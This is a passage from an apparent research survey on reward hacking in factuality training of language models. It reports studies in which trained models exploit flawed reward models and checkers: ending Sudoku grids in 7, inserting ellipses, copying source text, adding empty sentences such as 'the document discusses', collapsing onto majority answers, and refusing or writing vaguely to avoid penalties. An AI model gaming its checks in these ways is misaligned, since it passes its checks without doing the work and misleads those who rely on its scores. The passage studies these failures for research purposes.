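The choice of source can change which model looks better. Amatya and colleagues found that the untrained model's biography precision was 35% when claims were checked with web search and 14% when they were checked against Wikipedia. The web also supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported. For the methods that wrote at length, the two sources led to the same verdict on about three quarters of claims.

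The ranking of the methods also changed. Two tuned models scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia evidence. One was trained with the method of Xilun Chen and colleagues, and its lead with Wikipedia evidence was statistically significant. The other was trained with FLAME, a preference-tuning method that ranks answers by factual precision. KnowRL scored significantly below the untrained model with both sources. A reward based on one source could therefore reinforce a change that would lower the score based on the other.

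This reversal does not suggest that the model learned to exploit web search. Its training reward used web evidence, so exploitation should have made it look better with web evidence than with Wikipedia, but the opposite happened. FactAlign's released model also gained about as much with Wikipedia evidence (3.1 points) as with web evidence (2.7 points), so its improvement does not depend on one source's errors.

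Missing evidence does little harm when it lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt by a similar amount, because online training compares those answers with each other. In the last row of the table above, for example, scores from the reward with a missing rule were more than 0.3 below the true ones, yet the model learned about as much as with exact rewards. The risk comes from prompts that let the model choose which facts to include, such as a request for a biography, because one answer can be much easier to confirm than another.

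No one has yet tested whether factuality training moves models toward well-documented facts. The Te Kanawa answer shows that the reward can favor such a shift. To show that training causes it, researchers would have to compare how easy it is to confirm the true claims a model makes before training and those it makes afterward.

### Verdicts

The model that judges the text can respond to features unrelated to truth. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) studied how such errors get into reward models that learn from labeled examples, and how training then amplifies them. They started with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. A small model was given the beginning of a grid to complete, and its reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the completed grid was to be valid.

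Pang and colleagues built a different flaw into the classifier's training data in each of three experiments:

- Noisy labels: out of a million grids, 500 invalid ones carried the label "valid". All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did.
- A spurious correlation: almost all the invalid grids repeated a number in their last nine cells, so the classifier could do well by checking only those cells.
- Shifted inputs: every grid ended in 1, so the classifier never saw any other ending.

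| Flaw | Classifier's test accuracy (%) | Average reward in training | Valid grids in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 99.3 | above 0.8 | under 15 |
| Spurious correlation | 99.9 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Shifted inputs | 96.5 | above 0.8 | under 10 |

The figures of 0.96 and 7% are calculated from published counts for the first 1,500 training steps.

In every case, the classifier scored very well on test data that shared the flaw. Only 0.05% of the examples had noisy labels, but after training, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7. A model trained only to imitate the grids labeled "valid", including the 500 bad ones, completed 75% of its grids correctly. In the experiment with shifted inputs, the classifier accepted 0.1% of invalid grids that ended in 1 and 65.9% of those that ended in another number.

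The same thing happened with real text when Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on expert annotations of translation errors and used it to reward a Chinese–English translation model word by word. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, and after training, more than three quarters of the model's translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 23.1 to at most 21.0. In another run, the model inserted the word "conduct" where it made no sense. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such words would lead the model to insert others that are harder to notice.

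In two further experiments, the reward model scored kinds of text that were rare or absent in its data. One experiment rewarded summaries that a classifier labeled as faithful to a set of articles. The classifier was 79% accurate, but the shortest summary in its data had seven tokens. After training, over 90% of the summarization model's outputs had two tokens or fewer. The other experiment used BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality whose data contained very few long or repetitive translations. On long inputs, BLEURT scored highly repetitive translations slightly above ordinary ones (42.7 against 42.3), and the translation model became more repetitive as its BLEURT score rose. A stronger KL penalty did not remove the problem.

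These were small, specialized models, and Pang and colleagues say they aimed to show that such failures can happen, not that they always do. Many factuality checkers use a general-purpose language model for verdicts instead of a classifier trained for the task, so their errors may follow different patterns.

#### Partial matches and loose readings

Language models that act as judges make recurring errors, and training can multiply them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the study described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which a weak judge marked answers to medical questions against a list of criteria and its errors grew during training. It also reports a similar study on science questions. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the weak judge's decision to give credit for a criterion as wrong only if three stronger models all rejected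 it.

Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria. Among the science criteria it newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort by cause the 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or an answer that only matched the topic. These proportions barely changed during training, which produced more of the judges' existing kinds of error and few new ones. The proportions were also similar for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors.

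A factuality checker could make the same mistakes. If a claim gives both the year and the city of someone's birth and the evidence confirms only the year, the checker might accept the whole claim. A model could exploit this by attaching guesses to facts that are easy to confirm. Mahmoud and colleagues show that models can learn to exploit lenient verdicts on whole answers, but it is still a prediction that they would learn to exploit lenient verdicts on single claims.

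#### Changes in style

Factuality training also changes how models write, which could affect how the checker extracts and judges claims. Tian and colleagues noticed that their tuned models used simpler, more direct sentences and fewer casual phrases, and that some biographies were no longer in chronological order. GPT-4 rated the model tuned on FActScore as less conversational than its starting model on 77.5% of 40 questions for one base model and 65.6% of 32 questions for another.

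Plain sentences may be easier to split into claims and confirm, so a checker could reward the style itself. But the shift toward plain sentences could also be harmless, and people also rated the tuned model as more accurate. Writing the same claims in the styles used before and after tuning, then comparing the checker's verdicts, would test whether style alone affects the score.

The repetition that Ramnath and colleagues observed is more suggestive, because a model can easily get a "yes" by repeating a safe statement if the judge is asked only whether the text is factually correct. But they saw similar repetition in a larger model not trained on this reward, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed.

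### The model's own confidence as a reward

Some rewards use a model's confidence instead of outside evidence. In the version by Tian and colleagues, GPT-3.5 turns each claim in a response into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A language model then answers the question 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those answers that fall in the largest matching group, and the response's score is the average over its claims.

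This score measures how consistent the answers are, whether or not they are right. If 18 of the 20 answers give the same wrong birthplace, the claim scores 0.9. If 11 give the correct year of a prize and the rest give other years, the claim scores 0.55. As Tian and colleagues describe the method, the score also doesn't depend on whether the most common answer matches the original claim. A vague question can lower the score too, since some answers to "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could be about music and others about sport.

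Confidence is still useful on average, because language models tend to be right more often when they are more certain, and tuning on these scores did raise precision. But even if 90% of claims with a score of 0.9 are true, the other 10% receive the same reward. Training therefore favors those false claims too, including the errors that the model repeats most consistently.

How answers were matched also affected the results. In biographies, tuning with a simple word comparison led to a precision of 84%, against 79% with GPT-3.5, although Tian and colleagues had expected GPT-3.5 to be better at recognizing answers with the same meaning. They suspect that the word comparison's errors were more consistent and so distorted the ranking of answers less.

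#### When confidence changes during training

Before training, Tian and colleagues took all their confidence scores from an untuned Llama model, so the tuned model could not raise its reward by becoming more certain. A model trained online can do so if it also supplies the confidence scores. In test-time reinforcement learning, for example, a model answers a problem several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority.

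Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the wrong answer and 0 for the right one. By the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, the right answer's share falls to 8% at β = 0.5 and to about 0.003% at β = 0.1. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging exploration equally across all answers does not fix this. Such encouragement can keep the right answer among the samples but cannot move it ahead of a wrong majority.

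Models have exploited such rewards in experiments. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. After extended training, the reward suddenly jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

Other confidence measures fail in different ways. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewarding the probability of a whole answer made answers too short, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token made answers repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was based on majority voting or a measure called self-certainty.

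*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports stable training when self-certainty was used only to weight answers relative to each other. Directly maximizing self-certainty raised accuracy at first but then led to collapse. The 2026 study concludes that training on rewards of this kind eventually collapses whatever the settings, although training on self-certainty did not collapse within one pass through the study's data. The stable result may therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

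A separate reward model would prevent the tuned model from inflating its own confidence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for long factual answers, trains one to judge claims using a model's existing knowledge. But if the reward model has learned the same false belief as the model it scores, it will still reward the error.

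## Summaries trained against consistency checkers

When a model summarizes an article or answers a question from given passages, the checker only judges whether the text agrees with the source. It counts a true statement as an error if the source doesn't contain it, and it accepts a false statement repeated from the source. This avoids the mistakes that come from searching for evidence, but it also lets the model easily get a perfect score by copying sentences from the source. The checker would be right to accept them, but they would be excerpts rather than the summary a reader wanted.

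### Entailment as a reward

One text entails another if someone who read the first would conclude that the second is very likely true. "The mayor resigned on Monday" entails "The mayor resigned", but not "The mayor resigned over a scandal". An entailment model is a classifier trained on labeled pairs of texts. Given an article and a summary, it estimates the probability that the article entails the summary. A summarization model can then be trained with the logarithm of that probability as a reward.

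Unlike the claim-based metrics, such a classifier usually judges the summary as a whole, so one unsupported detail is enough for rejection. Suppose the article supports each detail independently with probability p₁, p₂ and so on. The log-probability that it supports all of them is

$$\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n$$

Every term in this sum is zero or negative, so adding a detail cannot raise the reward, and adding an uncertain one lowers it. Even with a perfect entailment model, the reward would therefore favor summaries that copy the article or say very little.

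### An early test on news summaries

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) tested this reward on XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC articles. The first sentence of each article serves as the reference summary of the rest, so it often contains facts the rest never mentions. Earlier work found that only about 20% of these summaries follow from their articles, and models trained on them also learn to add unsupported details.

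The researchers first trained T5 language models on the references, then continued with online reinforcement learning on this reward:

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the article, y is the summary and the second term is the KL penalty. One version used a weak penalty (α = 0.1), and the other used a strong one (α = 0.2) and sampled less randomly. The largest summarizer and the entailment classifier each had 11 billion parameters.

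Roit and colleagues then had people rate summaries of 100 test articles. Three raters answered yes or no to whether each summary was understandable, was supported by the article, captured the main idea and was concise. They had to answer "no" for even a slight fault. The table gives results for the largest model. "Filtered" is a comparison model trained only on references that the classifier accepted, and "coverage" is the share of a summary's words that also appear in the article.

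| | Classifier accepts (%) | Supported, raters (%) | Main idea, raters (%) | Concise, raters (%) | Length (words) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 | 68.9 |
| Filtered | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 | 69.2 |
| Strong KL penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 | 72.1 |
| Weak KL penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 | 75.0 |

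With the weak penalty, the classifier's score rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, so the improvement was real. The weak penalty also led to better ratings than the strong one for support, main idea and conciseness. In this case, the strong penalty kept the model close to the starting model and mostly preserved its errors.

#### What the ratings say about the classifier

The classifier can become less reliable even when both scores rise by similar amounts. Before training, the classifier rejected 36% of summaries and the raters rejected 73%. Even if the raters also rejected every summary the classifier rejected, the classifier must have accepted at least half of those the raters found unsupported. After training with the weak penalty, the classifier rejected only 5% and the raters 43%, so it must have accepted at least 88% of the unsupported summaries.

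The same figures limit how well the classifier and the raters could have agreed. The highest possible agreement barely changed with training, from 63% to 62%, but the highest possible kappa fell from 0.35 to 0.14. These limits are approximate because the classifier judged the whole test set, while the raters judged 100 summaries. Roit and colleagues do not report agreement on individual summaries, which would settle the question.

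The fall in kappa would be expected if training removed the errors the classifier could detect and left the rest. In the summaries that most raters found unsupported, the typical error was an added name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which he had been, but the article never gave his job. The classifier accepted most of these summaries, and Roit and colleagues suspect that it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the article. It now rejected only 5% of summaries, so it could do little to correct the remaining errors.

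The ratings also don't measure how much information the summaries lost. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's output changed during training, mostly from rejecting a summary to accepting it. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the grounds for an arrest. In 13, it had become less specific, for example replacing "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". The conciseness question rewards such cuts, and raters weren't asked whether a useful detail was missing.

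Smaller models learned to write bad summaries more easily. When Roit and colleagues compared model sizes, the model with 220 million parameters came to write summaries half as long as the references, while the average length of the two larger models' summaries changed only slightly.

### Separating copying from better summarizing

Coverage rose by six points in the experiment by Roit and colleagues, so some of the improvement may have come from copying. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a way to measure how much in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They call a summary faithful if the article supports it, and they compare each system's faithfulness with that of a control that copies just as much.

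The controls are four BART models with no special training for faithfulness. Each was trained on a different quarter of the training examples, sorted by the coverage of their reference summaries. People judged the faithfulness of 200 summaries from each model. Plotting faithfulness against coverage for the four models gives a trade-off curve, which shows how faithful a system can become just by copying more. A system improves "effective faithfulness" only if it lies above the curve.

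The table shows their results for Gigaword, a set of news headlines. The last column is linearly interpolated between the four controls.

| | Coverage (%) | Faithful, raters (%) | Curve at the same coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1, least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 | – |
| Control 2 | 60.6 | 79.5 | – |
| Control 3 | 73.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Control 4, most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 | – |
| Trained on all data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
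| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Trained with DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Loss truncation ignores the training examples that the model predicts worst. The DAE model was trained only on words accepted by DAE, an automatic consistency metric. Both methods produced more faithful summaries than the model trained on all the data, but neither reached the curve. On a second dataset, made up of how-to articles, the DAE model was above the curve and loss truncation was still below it.

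Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the gains came from copying, but the Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. Loss truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points, and its 3.4-point increase in coverage would account for only about 0.6 of those points on that part of the curve. The method still had no advantage over choosing different training examples, since control 3 was about as faithful and copied less. With 200 summaries per system, differences of one or two points could also be chance.

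Faithfulness can improve without more copying. The selector in the last row generates a summary with each of the four controls and picks the least copied one that passes a checker fine-tuned on human labels. Its summaries were slightly more faithful than those of the model trained on all the data, and copied less. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human verdicts instead of the checker to choose among the four summaries, 98% of the chosen summaries were faithful, at a coverage of only 64%.

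Nobody has published such a curve for the models that Roit and colleagues trained. But even at the steepest slope of the Gigaword curve, six points of coverage would add only about five points of faithfulness, far less than the 29-point rise in the models' ratings. Coverage should also rise when a model stops inventing names, because invented names are not in the article. Copying therefore probably explains little of the improvement.

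### What consistency checkers favor

Two studies that scored fixed texts, without training a model, found features of the text that raise a checker's score. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics, including the entailment-based SummaC, the specialized checkers AlignScore and MiniCheck, and a prompt for GPT-4o-mini. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document.

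Adding either text to a summary raised the scores of most metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as having a person correct the summary's errors. In one example, chosen because the effect was large, AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Appending a random sentence from the source to an inconsistent summary had a similar effect on most metrics, even though the error remained. Adding text would never raise the score from an accurate entailment model, but it can raise the score from metrics that rate parts of a summary and combine the results, because a high-scoring sentence offsets a low-scoring one.

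The GPT-4o-mini prompt was much harder to fool but had another weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it encyclopedia articles altered to contradict well-known facts. In about 3% of cases, it scored a summary with the real fact above one that matched the article. With unaltered articles, it made the equivalent mistake in 0.2% of cases. This is the same kind of mistake as accepting O'Malley's job title because it happened to be true.

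In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) studied five checkers on 11 datasets with human labels. They measured how many of a claim's word pairs also occurred in the source. The checkers tended to reject supported claims with little overlap, which penalizes paraphrase, and to accept unsupported claims with a lot of overlap. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap.

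A second bias comes from splitting long documents. A checker that can read only short texts scores a claim against each chunk of the source and keeps the highest score. If a claim combines facts from two chunks, neither chunk supports it fully. Godbole and Jia ran the same checker with whole documents and with 500-word chunks. When splitting separated the words that a claim shared with the source, more than 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of the 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

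These biases suggest what training would favor. As before, a sentence earns credit with probability pa + (1 − p)b, where p is the probability that the source supports it, and a and b are the shares of supported and unsupported sentences that the checker accepts. The figures below are invented, except for b = 0.50 for near-copies, which follows Godbole and Jia's result.

| How the model writes the sentence | p | a | b | Chance of credit |
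|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it from the source | 1.00 | 0.98 | – | 0.98 |
| Changes or joins copied fragments | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Puts it in its own words | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

In this example, copying scores highest, and a near-copy scores higher than a paraphrase even though the near-copy is twice as likely to be wrong. Training on such a checker would also reward a model for taking each sentence from a single passage and for adding empty sentences that the checker accepts.

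### Copying during training

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, tested the predictions about copying and empty sentences. Their models answered questions from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences supported according to a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, one of the checkers Godbole and Jia had studied. A sentence counted as copied if at least half of its words were in verbatim matches of five words or more. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the checker accepts, the reward is

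$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copying more therefore raises the reward whenever s_c is larger than s_a, which was true of every model and dataset examined before training. In a set of human-labeled answers, 12.2% of self-written sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones, so even a checker that agreed perfectly with these labels would reward copying.

The table shows the results of Pham and colleagues training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. "Copied" is the share of words in verbatim matches. An empty sentence is one the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released." for a question about a song. Exact match compares the answers with known correct ones.

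| | Reward | Exact match (%) | Words | Copied (%) | Refused (%) | Empty sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
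| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

When trained with GRPO and no penalty, the model scored nearly perfectly, but its answers were only about 14 words long and mostly copied. Adding a KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and more sentences were empty. With a penalty on copying instead, the model refused nearly two thirds of the questions and still scored 92.0. The refusals must have averaged at least 88 even if every other answer scored 100, so the checker accepted most of the sentences in them as supported.

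Using preference pairs whose two answers copied about equally reduced the increase in copying but did not stop it. These pairs did not directly favor copying, but training on the better-supported answers still moved the model toward the wording of the passages.

Some of the improvement was real. Gemma-4-31B, which played no part in training, judged the sentences that the models wrote themselves. Across five datasets, it found an average of 4.7% of these sentences unsupported before training with the KL penalty and 3.9% after. But the answers after training also contained slightly fewer supported sentences that the models wrote themselves. Each of these training methods was run only once per model.

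Copying was a much bigger problem in the Qwen experiment than for Roit and colleagues, possibly because the models differed before reinforcement learning. The XSum model rarely copied several words in a row, so training had few copied sentences to reinforce, whereas more than a third of Qwen's text was already copied. Roit and colleagues also used a KL penalty in every run, which may have limited copying. Neither experiment measured whether training makes errors in near-copied sentences more common, or whether it discourages sentences that combine distant parts of the source.

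### When there are few errors left to remove

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) trained four summarization models with DPO. They scored pairs of similar summaries with two metrics that take little compute, SummaC and a measure of similarity to the source, and kept only the pairs that both metrics ranked the same way. This is a sensible precaution because different checkers make different mistakes. In Godbole and Jia's study, two with nearly equal accuracy often disagreed about which claims to reject.

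Scores on two other metrics, AlignScore and FactCC, rose for all four models on both XSum and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts. These metrics are only partly independent of the reward. Ramprasad and Wallace found that the same empty phrases raise both SummaC and AlignScore, and Ladhak and colleagues found that FactCC scores rise with copying. The main results do not include a measure of copying, and the study had no human ratings.

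For each dataset, ChatGPT compared the overall quality of 500 summaries from each tuned model with that of summaries from its starting model. The first two columns give the AlignScore before training and the points gained.

| | AlignScore before | Gain | Tuned summary preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 61.9 | 24.7 | 51.4 |
| GPT-J, XSum | 59.7 | 16.1 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA, XSum | 86.1 | 2.6 | 42.0 |
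| DeepSeek, XSum | 82.5 | 0.7 | 39.0 |
| BART, TL;DR | 84.9 | 9.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-J, TL;DR | 89.6 | 4.2 | 46.8 |
| LLaMA, TL;DR | 91.4 | 2.1 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek, TL;DR | 89.1 | 1.8 | 40.8 |

The tuned summaries lost more often than they won in seven of the eight comparisons, and in five the difference was too large to be due to chance. Ye and colleagues concluded from ChatGPT's explanations that it preferred the more detailed summaries, while the tuned models had dropped details to avoid mistakes. The researchers consider some of those details unnecessary.

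On each dataset, the models that gained least on AlignScore also lost the most comparisons. This may be because BART's XSum summaries contained many errors to remove, whereas the newer models' summaries had fewer, so tuning mainly removed detail from them. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't establish the cause. But this explanation would also help explain why raters in Roit and colleagues' experiment liked the tuned summaries so much better, since only 27% of the starting model's summaries were fully supported.

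## Reward designs meant to resist gaming

Most factuality rewards give partial credit, so filler can make up for errors. A simple remedy is to give no credit to an answer that contains any error.

### One error, no reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tests this idea. Before training, Tong Chen and colleagues took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those that called for checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched Google using the answer already in the dataset and saved up to ten web pages, dropping prompts with fewer than three.

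During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, then reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages together and looks for contradictions:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GRPO with a KL penalty then trains the model on these rewards. The verifier checks each answer in one pass instead of claim by claim, so it runs two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

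The table compares this reward with a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence does not support, or one minus factual precision. For short questions, it is the share of wrong answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge the quality of answers to general requests, and the last row also covers instructions, knowledge, reasoning and code.

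| | Original model | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, long answers (%) | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| – biographies | 76.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| – WildHallucinations | 47.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Hallucination, short questions (%) | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Average of ten skill tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

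On long answers, the all-or-nothing reward was only slightly better than the VeriScore reward, and the two tied on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other subjects. They differed more in answer quality. The VeriScore reward lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it by 0.8. The pattern was the same for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, though the VeriScore reward lowered its score less, from 41.7 to 38.4.

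Two differences complicate this comparison. First, Tong Chen and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as the share of supported claims, with no term for relevance. Xilun Chen and colleagues found that such a term raised the win rate, so its absence may explain part of the gap. Second, Tong Chen and colleagues stopped training when a skill score fell by more than 10%, so they ended the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps instead of 2,000.

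The biographies provide the best evidence that the model became more selective. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the reduction was therefore in unsupported claims.

### Which kinds of gaming it resists

The all-or-nothing reward removes the incentive to pad. Filler cannot offset an error, and each extra claim is another chance to fail.

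For the same reason, the reward favors brevity. If each claim is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, ten claims are all true 60% of the time and three claims 86% of the time. The size of this effect depends on the model's accuracy. At the KL-penalized optimum, the probability of an accepted answer relative to a rejected one grows by a factor of exp(1/β). The values of β here are 0.001 and 0.003, so rejected answers would almost disappear, while accepted answers would keep their original proportions to each other.

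The table applies this to a model that initially writes ten claims 90% of the time and three claims 10% of the time, with a verifier assumed to make no mistakes.

| Chance that each claim is true | Ten claims pass (%) | Three claims pass (%) | Three-claim answers at the optimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 86 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 11 | 51 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 93 |

Writing less raises reward a lot for an inaccurate model but only a little for an accurate one. GRPO strengthens this incentive. When ten-claim answers pass 11% of the time, about 40% of groups of eight contain no passing answer. If one answer in such a group were instead a short one that passed, its advantage would be about 2.6.

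The reward can also encourage vagueness more strongly than a reward based on precision (the share of claims that are true). Suppose an answer contains nine claims that are each 95% likely to be true and a birth date that is 50% likely to be right. Replacing the date with the century, which is 99% likely to be right, raises expected precision by 0.05, but it raises the chance that every claim is true, and so earns a full reward, from 32% to 62%.

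#### Refusals

A refusal contradicts nothing, so it receives a reward of 1, the same as a perfect answer. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 1 by the formula for refusal payoffs, so refusing is at least as good as answering, however confident the model is.

The model still did not refuse everything. On PopQA, a set of short questions about subjects of varying fame, it refused 55.2% of questions after training. The published rates imply that wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20.4% to 18.0%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, whereas random refusals would have left it unchanged. When Tong Chen and colleagues told the model to always give its best guess, it was as accurate as before training.

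One likely reason is that the model has no incentive to refuse a question it always gets right. All eight answers earn a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. Refusals gain an advantage only on prompts where some answers fail. However, Che and colleagues showed that refusals learned on hard questions can spread to easy ones, and this reward would not penalize that.

#### The KL penalty

Tong Chen and colleagues found that the model could game the reward when the KL penalty was weak. With a coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers, which lowered its hallucination rate but also its AlpacaEval score. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this.

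The main Qwen3-8B run nevertheless used a penalty of 0.001, and its AlpacaEval score held up. The ablation may have used the 4B model, whose main run used 0.003. If so, the safe value depends on the model, and anyone applying the method to a new model would have to search for it. The theoretical optimum is almost the same at both values, so the penalty must have worked by limiting how far the model moved during training.

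#### Three variants that failed

To find out which part of the design mattered, the researchers tried three other rewards:

- **Thresholded VeriScore** gave 1 if at least half of the claims were supported. Answer quality still fell.
- **Conflict-only VeriScore** gave the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model wrote correct but less relevant statements.
- **A rating from 0 to 10** came from the same verifier reading the whole answer. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier preferred.

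Tong Chen and colleagues conclude that a reward has to be binary and judge the whole answer, but the variants they tested support this only in part. If the reward requires only half the claims to be supported, padding still works, because four supported filler claims can offset four errors. Testing the conclusion would also require a claim-by-claim checker that gives 1 only if every claim passes, which they did not try.

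In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model with an all-or-nothing reward computed from separate claims and another with a reward based on the share of supported claims. The model given partial credit had slightly higher accuracy per claim, and the two models differed little in their share of fully correct answers. The all-or-nothing reward therefore gave no clear benefit in their setup.

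#### Claims on which the documents are silent

The verifier's instructions allow information that is missing from the documents, as long as nothing contradicts it. This protects true but obscure claims, which VeriScore rejects. If none of the passages are relevant, every answer receives a reward of 1, so the model learns nothing from that prompt rather than something wrong.

But a contradiction check also accepts an invented detail if no document mentions the subject. More than nine in ten of the unsupported claims that Song and colleagues examined were inconclusive rather than contradicted, so a contradiction check on the same evidence would accept them. Full web pages should reveal more contradictions than search snippets do, but the pages came from a search for one particular answer, so they may not cover what a different answer says.

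A model could exploit this by inventing details too obscure to contradict. That did not dominate the results on biographies. The evaluation counted claims without evidence as errors, and the number of such claims fell from about 21 to 5. The evaluation also used GPT-4.1 to extract claims and GPT-4.1 mini to judge them. Both are different models from the verifier, so the gains are unlikely to come only from one verifier's quirks. However, no people judged any of the outputs.

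#### A second comparison

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained each of five models separately with the all-or-nothing reward and with a VeriScore reward that included terms for detail and relevance. For every model, average F1@K on five benchmarks differed by less than 0.7 points between the two rewards, and neither reward was consistently ahead.

The gains were also much smaller than in the original experiment. For Qwen3-8B, the all-or-nothing reward raised average precision from 60.2% to 62.7% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 76.2%, leaving F1@K almost unchanged (65.6 to 65.8). On biographies, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas Tong Chen and colleagues had measured a rise from 23.8% to 54.2%. Luo and colleagues used both rewards as baselines for their own method, and may have trained those baselines for less time or with less tuning. Still, the all-or-nothing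 reward's original advantage over VeriScore has not yet been reproduced against a VeriScore reward with a relevance term.

### Rewarding information density

One way to counter brevity is to charge for it directly. Wang and colleagues used the reward

$$R = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

where f_claim is 1 if a set of reference documents supports every claim and 0 otherwise. Unlike the contradiction check, this rule rejects fabrications on which the documents are silent. The format penalty applies to garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 1 for an answer that gives only what the question requires, 0.5 for one with some additional information and 0 for a rich answer. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, makes all these judgments. There is no KL penalty.

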